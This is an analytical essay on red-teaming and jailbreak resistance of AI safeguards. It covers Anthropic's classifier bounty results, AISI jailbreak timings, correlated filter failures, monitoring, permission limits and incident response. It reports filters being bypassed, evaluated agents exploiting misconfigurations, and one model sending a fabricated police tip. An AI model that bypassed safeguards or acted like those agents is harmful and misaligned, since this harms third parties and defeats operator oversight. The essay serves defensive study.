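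Participants did find lesser failures. They extracted some harmful information, although nobody got more than six of the ten answers in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 further tokens after a filter had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the filters, which is reasonable when evaluating the filters alone, but a user of the whole system would still have received the text.

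From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration system. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

The two groups tested different systems, so this jailbreak does not show that the first group missed it. The first group tested a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the second tested a less restrictive version that Anthropic developed later. The demonstration also covered only chemical weapons. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have had to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the filters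 unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in a real product.

The two results would have been compatible even if the systems had been identical. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a group that spends 4,720 hours will find none about 28% of the time. The results are also compatible if each active participant counts as one trial. With no successes among 183 people, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such person would succeed is 1.6%. In the public demonstration, 1 of 339 participants succeeded, or 0.3%, which is well below that bound. But one success may be enough if that person shares the jailbreak.

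Cunningham and colleagues extended the record to four successive filter systems. Further tests had found two general kinds of attack that could get past the older design, which filtered prompts and replies separately. The newer designs examine each reply together with its prompt. In the table, a high-risk failure is an attack that obtained more than five of eight forbidden answers, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak is an attack that obtained all eight at that level of detail.

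| Filter system | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The zero for the two-stage filter covers only what participants in the bounty programme found. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's more than half a million attempts therefore did not show what other attackers could do.

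The trend in the table is encouraging, but the last improvement may be due to chance. If the production system were no better than the two-stage filter, participants would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one high-risk failure in 198,000 attempts. Even at the oldest design's failure rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The protected models also differed, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between some rounds.

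### How many hours it takes to break a system

The one successful attack on the production system took its discoverer 30 hours, while all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736. A developer could truthfully report either number, but the total includes the time of everyone who failed, so it is a better measure of how rare success was. The 30 hours is closer to the time the attack would take a person with the right skills and ideas.

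The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts need to find a jailbreak, so its figures are more comparable to the 30 hours than to the 1,736. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers more than 30 leading systems, AISI says it found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. For biological misuse, though, the time its experts needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

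The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. That is a gain against casual attackers, but it doesn't mean the risk fell 40-fold. A determined attacker can spend seven hours on a jailbreak in a single working day, and other people can then copy it without repeating the search. The comparison also covers only two models and one kind of harm. Davies reports that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours in one case, while jailbreaks for other harmful content took about ten minutes, so an operator worried about fraud would learn little from the biological figure.

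Developers also cannot expect models to resist jailbreaks better automatically as they become more capable. In Davies's data, differences in capability account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. He attributes improvements in resistance to the effort companies put into safeguards.

Some companies now search for jailbreaks on a much larger scale. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that would take a single A100, a common AI processor, more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. There is no sound way to convert this into expert hours, because a program may spend most of its time on variations a person would skip, and may also find attacks no person would think of.

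OpenAI says it will continue the automated search while people use GPT-5.6, and that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, addresses them and tests again. If developers regularly published counts of such reports, with the time each attacker spent, outsiders could compare the developers' estimates with what happened later. System cards are not designed for this comparison. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for instance, come from offline tests except where noted.

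Outside testers can find more vulnerabilities before attackers do. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. But developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows what later attackers will find. According to the International AI Safety Report, several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons.

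## Which other measures reduce the remaining risk

A developer who cannot find every jailbreak before release can keep looking afterwards and limit the damage from the ones it has missed. In his preprint, Vassilev proposes that defenders keep looking for new adversarial prompts and update the policy to cover them, since a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones. He claims only that this "may be effective". NIST's announcement of his proof recommends that red teams work constantly, that developers harden the guardrails after each discovery, and that organisations build "operational resilience", which means limiting the impact of a successful attack and recovering quickly. This would be reasonable advice even without his theorems, because experiments have shown that testers miss attacks.

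The main measures address different gaps that a red-team exercise leaves:

| Measure | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| Automated tests after each change | Versions of the system that nobody has attacked |
| Bounties and public reports | Attacks that the team did not think of |
| Field tests and staged release | Differences between test prompts and real ones |
| Monitoring in use | Failures that appear only after release |
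| Limits on permissions and data flow | Damage from attacks that succeed |
| Incident response | The time for which the damage continues |

### Automated testing

A human red-team exercise may take weeks, so an operator can't repeat it after every edit, but a program can run attacks overnight. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, told Help Net Security that adversarial tests belong in the release process. Any change to the model, its instructions or an agent's set-up would then automatically start a predefined series of attacks.

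Testing more often mainly shortens the time that a change goes untested. If changes happen at random and a team tests every 90 days, the average change goes untested for 45 days. With nightly tests, the average falls to half a day. Triggering a test whenever something changes shortens the delay further, but this works only for changes the operator knows about. Providers sometimes alter a model without announcing it, so operators need scheduled tests as well.

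This method's weakness is that somebody has to write the attacks beforehand. Running the old attacks on CAISI's agent every night would have shown the same low success rate each time and missed the new attacks that usually worked. Programs that generate new attacks should do better, though they tend to repeat whatever trick works. According to draft slides from NIST (2026), the agency is developing agent-hijacking tests with automated red-teaming, and its staff also attack American companies' agent products by hand when the companies volunteer.

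A rule added to block a newly found jailbreak may also block legitimate requests, and every update creates a new version that nobody has red-teamed. Constant updating is therefore part of the reason for the constant red-teaming that Vassilev recommends.

### Bounties and public reports

A bounty programme pays outsiders for the failures they find, which brings in people with different skills and ideas. The Gray Swan competition is good evidence that this works, since its participants broke agents built on all 13 models.

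Bounties can buy many hours of searching cheaply because most participants earn nothing. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as they did in Anthropic's public demonstration, a $15,000 prize works out at about $4 an hour. Someone who expects to succeed in 30 hours would expect to earn $500 an hour. A bounty therefore probably attracts enthusiasts and a few very confident experts, but it may not attract a skilled attacker who can sell a jailbreak elsewhere for more. Participants also look for what earns the prize under the rules. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed.

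Reports from ordinary users can reveal failures that no prize covers, if the reports reach everyone who needs them. According to Vassilev, when attackers find a weakness in one company's system, somebody usually soon exploits it in another system that shares it. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises filings to NIST on the security of AI agents, in which Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed shared infrastructure that includes a database of AI vulnerabilities. The database would be modelled on CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known flaw in ordinary software a reference number.

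A CVE entry for a software flaw can usually list the version that fixes it. If a jailbreak has no such fix, a detailed public entry may help attackers more than operators, so a jailbreak database would probably have to restrict some of its contents.

### Field tests and staged release

In a staged release, a developer opens a system to a small group and expands access if no serious problems appear. Like the field tests in NIST's ARIA programme, a staged release shows what people actually ask, so the developer doesn't have to rely on testers' guesses.

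Staged release, in which a developer first opens a service to a small share of users, is good at catching moderately common failures early but poor at catching rare ones. Suppose a service expects 100 million requests a month and has a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. Releasing it to everyone would produce about 1,000 failures in the first month. Releasing it to only 1% of users would produce about 10, enough to reveal the problem if someone noticed them. If the harm rate were 1 in 10 million, the 1% release would have a 90% chance of producing no failures in that first month, and full release would then produce about 10 a month.

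The first users may also be unrepresentative. Attackers may not have access yet, or may save a working method until the system has more users worth attacking. The first stage can also end too early. All the successful attacks in Anthropic's week-long demonstration came in its last two days, so a developer who had planned a five-day first stage would have expanded access without seeing any of them.

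### Monitoring in use

Once a system is in use, its operator can record prompts, replies and tool actions, and flag suspicious ones for review. Monitoring covers the inputs that users and attackers send, so it avoids the sampling problem that weakens tests before release. But a monitor can only flag what it was designed or trained to detect, and a novel jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation.

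Monitoring for rare attacks also produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million daily requests are hostile, and the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will raise 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 12 will be real. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would occupy seven people full time. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce the work but miss more attacks.

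NIST's work suggests that monitoring is still immature. Its centre for AI standards held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems after deployment. The resulting March report (NIST, 2026) records repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. In May, more than 400 people discussed AI incidents at a further workshop. Participants warned that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss prompt injections and changes in a model's behaviour, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. They wanted systems to record more of what happens while an agent reasons and acts. Participants also raised the conflict between the value of such records to investigators and the sensitive information they can contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

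Some monitors can detect misbehavior without interpreting language. In guidance published in October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies suggest placing canaries in an agent's environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A canary is a decoy, such as a false password, in a place the agent has no reason to visit. If anyone uses it, the operator knows that the agent has left its permitted area, even if its conversation looks innocent. A canary doesn't detect harm that the agent does within that area. The agencies also want operators to red-team the monitors themselves.

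### What a second layer adds

Operators often combine several of these defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a filter on prompts and a filter on replies each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss an attack with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

If they miss exactly the same attacks, the combined rate is still 1%, and the second filter has added nothing. Over a million attacks, the difference is between 100 successes and 10,000. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, the combined rate is

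0.0001 + 0.0099 × ρ.

With a correlation of only 0.1, the rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent filters.

Two filters' misses can be correlated even if the filters share no code, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose 1% of attacks are hard, and each filter misses 90% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Each filter then misses about 1% of all attacks. Even if chance alone decides which hard attacks each filter misses, 81% of the hard attacks get past both. Together the filters therefore miss about 0.81% of all attacks, which is close to the 1% that one filter misses alone and far above the 0.01% expected if their misses were uncorrelated.

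The available evidence also suggests that similar layers fail together. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, and two general kinds of attack got past both of Anthropic's separate filters on prompts and replies. These attacks show that counting filters is a poor way to estimate protection. When Anthropic replaced the two filters with one for the whole exchange, the rate of high-risk failures roughly halved, though a drop at least that large would occur about 21% of the time even if the new design were no better.

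None of this evidence gives a value for ρ in a particular product. An operator can measure it by running every attack against each layer with the others switched off, then counting how many attacks pass all of them. That measurement would still underestimate the risk from a skilled attacker, who will look for attacks that pass every layer and reuse them.

Layers of defense are more likely to fail independently if they work in different ways. A disguise that gets past a filter on prompts may also get past a filter on replies, since both filters assess the meaning of text. The disguise has no effect on a rule that prevents the agent from contacting unknown computers.

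### Limits on permissions and data flow

An attacker can steal a user's files through prompt injection only if the agent reads outside material, can open the files and can send data out. If the operator removes the ability to send data out, the theft fails even when the model follows the hidden instruction. Similarly, if an agent can pay only approved accounts, and no more than $1,000 a day, a jailbreak cannot cost more than that in payments. The operator can enforce the limit in ordinary software that never reads the prompt.

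*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, relies heavily on limits of this kind. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. As ExecutiveGov explains, a recent executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The term therefore doesn't imply that the systems are smarter than people.

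The agencies advise giving an agent access only to the information, systems and tools that its task requires. Where possible, operators should run it on single-use infrastructure and let it reach only listed network addresses, through a monitored gateway. They should also limit communication between agents to the intended channels. The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

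The agencies wrote these practices mainly for agents that misbehave without any attacker. They define an "SI control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. They count actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, so a hijacked agent falls outside the definition. But the same technical limits work in both cases. For example, a network allowlist blocks a forbidden connection regardless of why the agent tried to make it.

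Amer and colleagues' proof about monitors that control every action gives strong theoretical support for such limits. Experimental evidence of how well operators apply them is harder to find, and recent incidents show that operators can make mistakes. An executive of the security company Mitiga describes one set of cases in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The instructions given to Anthropic's models described an offline simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. A strict network block would probably have contained the models.

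Correctly applied limits still allow harm within the agent's permissions. An agent that must edit a company's records can corrupt them, and an approved channel can carry data that the operator never meant to send. Tighter limits make an agent less useful, so operators will be tempted to relax them. The limits also do little to stop a chatbot from producing harmful text, such as instructions for a weapon, because it needs no tools to do so. The equivalent restriction for harmful text would be to remove dangerous material from the training data, which Vassilev lists among the possible guardrails. The developer then has to recognise that material in an enormous body of text, which again requires judging what text means.

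### Incident response

When harm continues until someone stops it, the loss depends on how long the operator takes to detect the incident and end it. If a hijacked agent sends $500 to the wrong account every hour, the loss is $12,000 if the operator notices and stops it after a day, and $864,000 if that takes 72 days. A red-team exercise can't shorten that delay unless the team also tests the operator's alarms and procedures.

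The Mitiga executive reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and that the incident went undetected for 72 days. He also writes that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm a Gemini breach. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in stressing the danger, and the three figures measure different delays, in detection, notification and confirmation. They still suggest that even well-funded developers can take months to complete steps that should take hours.

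NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to prepare for incidents by defining what counts as an incident or near miss, scoring its severity, running drills, building mechanisms to stop an agent rapidly, and giving outsiders a way to report harm. For the later stages, The Vanguard USA recommends shutdown policies for cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. It also recommends that organisations preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. The agencies also ask for voluntary reports of incidents and near misses, and for public disclosure as early as feasible where appropriate.

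According to ExecutiveGov, participants at the May workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because the agent may have access to many connected services. The operator may also have to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions. Incidents can also be hard to investigate, because the same model can behave differently when investigators try to reproduce them. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and wants operators to be able to observe and contain them. An operator who can't tell how far a failure has spread may have to shut down a whole service when shutting down one part would have been enough.

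Some failures also happen too quickly for people to intervene, a concern that MeriTalk reports from the workshop. An automatic shutdown is faster, but a false alarm would interrupt a working service. No response can undo some harms, such as publishing a secret, so the permission limit has to prevent them the first time.

Official guidance is still incomplete. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both wrote in filings to NIST that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The October definition covers such agents when they act without instructions. The executive from Mitiga objects that it leaves out prompt injection, and that the document is aimed at developers, although the victims in the cases he lists were not training or evaluating agents. NIST's May proposal to handle cyberattacks on AI separately from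 misuse and malfunction partly answers his first objection.

NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on that report, lists planned work, including an update of the agency's main guidance on cybersecurity incidents, more work on monitoring and evidence, and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. MeriTalk notes that the plan has no deadlines. Operators therefore can't wait for NIST to settle who should act when one company's model, running in another company's product, harms a third party.

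### Can defenders make attacks too expensive?

Vassilev wants defenders to reach a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He also calls this an economic equilibrium, in which breaking an AI system becomes "financially prohibitive". These are slightly different goals, because an attacker may be able to afford an attack that isn't worth making. For an attacker who only wants money, an attack is worthwhile if

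p × G > c,

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from success and c is the cost of trying.

The UK AI Security Institute took 10 minutes to find a biological-misuse jailbreak on one model and 7 hours on a later one. At an assumed $200 an hour, a rough estimate of c, the cost of finding a jailbreak, is $33 for the first model and $1,400 for the second. A cost of $1,400 would deter someone who hoped to make $100, but not a criminal group expecting $50,000. An attacker with $1 million would run out of money at that hourly rate only if a jailbreak took 5,000 hours to find, about 700 times as long as on the later model.

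Sharing a jailbreak lowers the cost per attacker further. If 1,000 people use the $1,400 jailbreak before the developer blocks it, the cost is $1.40 each. Fast updates help because they shorten the time attackers have to reuse a jailbreak, even if they don't make jailbreaks harder to find.

Automation could further reduce the cost of finding a failure. Attempts against Anthropic's production filters produced one high-risk failure in 198,000. If a program could match that rate, finding a failure would cost about $2,000 at one cent per attempt, or about $200 at a tenth of a cent. Defenders can use the same tools before release, but they pay for a much broader search because an attacker needs only one method that works. OpenAI's automated search of more than 700,000 processor hours would cost more than $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

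Defenders have an advantage when attackers must use the developer's own service. The provider can easily notice a person who sends 198,000 suspicious prompts, then close the account or limit how fast it can send them. Attackers can partly avoid this by developing an attack on an open model that they run privately, then trying it on the protected one. Only some attacks transfer this way, so the provider's controls probably make attacks harder by an amount that varies a great deal.

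The aim is least convincing for governments and other well-funded attackers. Vassilev says that finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a nation state, so even the older security model he uses for comparison did not make attacks too expensive for them. A government may also value an attack for non-financial reasons. Against these attackers, reducing G is more promising than raising c. If an agent has no access to military files, even an attacker with an unlimited budget can't get them by hijacking it.

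Developers pay for most of the testing and updating, and probably recover some of the cost from customers. Vassilev accepts that the work may be expensive, calling this "the cost of even partial security". But much of the damage can fall on people who are neither. The Mitiga executive says about half of the incidents he examined reached an outside party. Those incidents involved agents acting without authorisation during training or evaluation, so they don't measure losses from jailbreaks, but the incentive is similar. A company that doesn't pay for harm to strangers has a reason to stop spending on security too early. Better contracts, which participants in NIST's workshop asked for, could require a vendor to notify its customers and share evidence, but they would do little to protect people who have no contract with the vendor.

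### Whether red-teaming takes effort away from safer design

Critics of red-teaming can argue that finding more jailbreaks takes time away from building a system in which jailbreaks do little damage. A patch may stop one family of attacks but leave others to be found, while removing an agent's access to the payment system stops every attack that depends on that access. Glukhov and colleagues' view of censorship as a computer security problem supports this argument. An organisation with a small budget could easily spend it all on finding and patching jailbreaks, especially if customers and regulators ask whether it has red-teamed its product but not what the product can access.

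Defenders of red-teaming reply that designers can protect only against failures they have thought of. The six public cases that Feffer and colleagues surveyed support this, as does CAISI's success in hijacking an agent that had done well on a fixed test. Permission limits offer little help with failures in a chatbot's text, and it is hard to name a better way than red-teaming to find unknown failures of this kind before release.

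Safer designs also need adversarial testing. The October guidance advises operators to red-team their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, and to use AI systems only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. A team that had tried to reach the internet from Anthropic's test machines would have found the open connection in minutes. Testing controls can also come closer to complete coverage, because a tester can't try every prompt but can compare a list of 20 permitted addresses with what the network actually allows, and can check each of an agent's ten tools for unneeded permissions.

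The critics therefore seem right that operators of an agent with powerful tools should restrict its permissions first and then have a red team attack the restricted agent. A chatbot without tools has much less to restrict, so its developer has more reason to spend money on finding failures and monitoring for those that remain.
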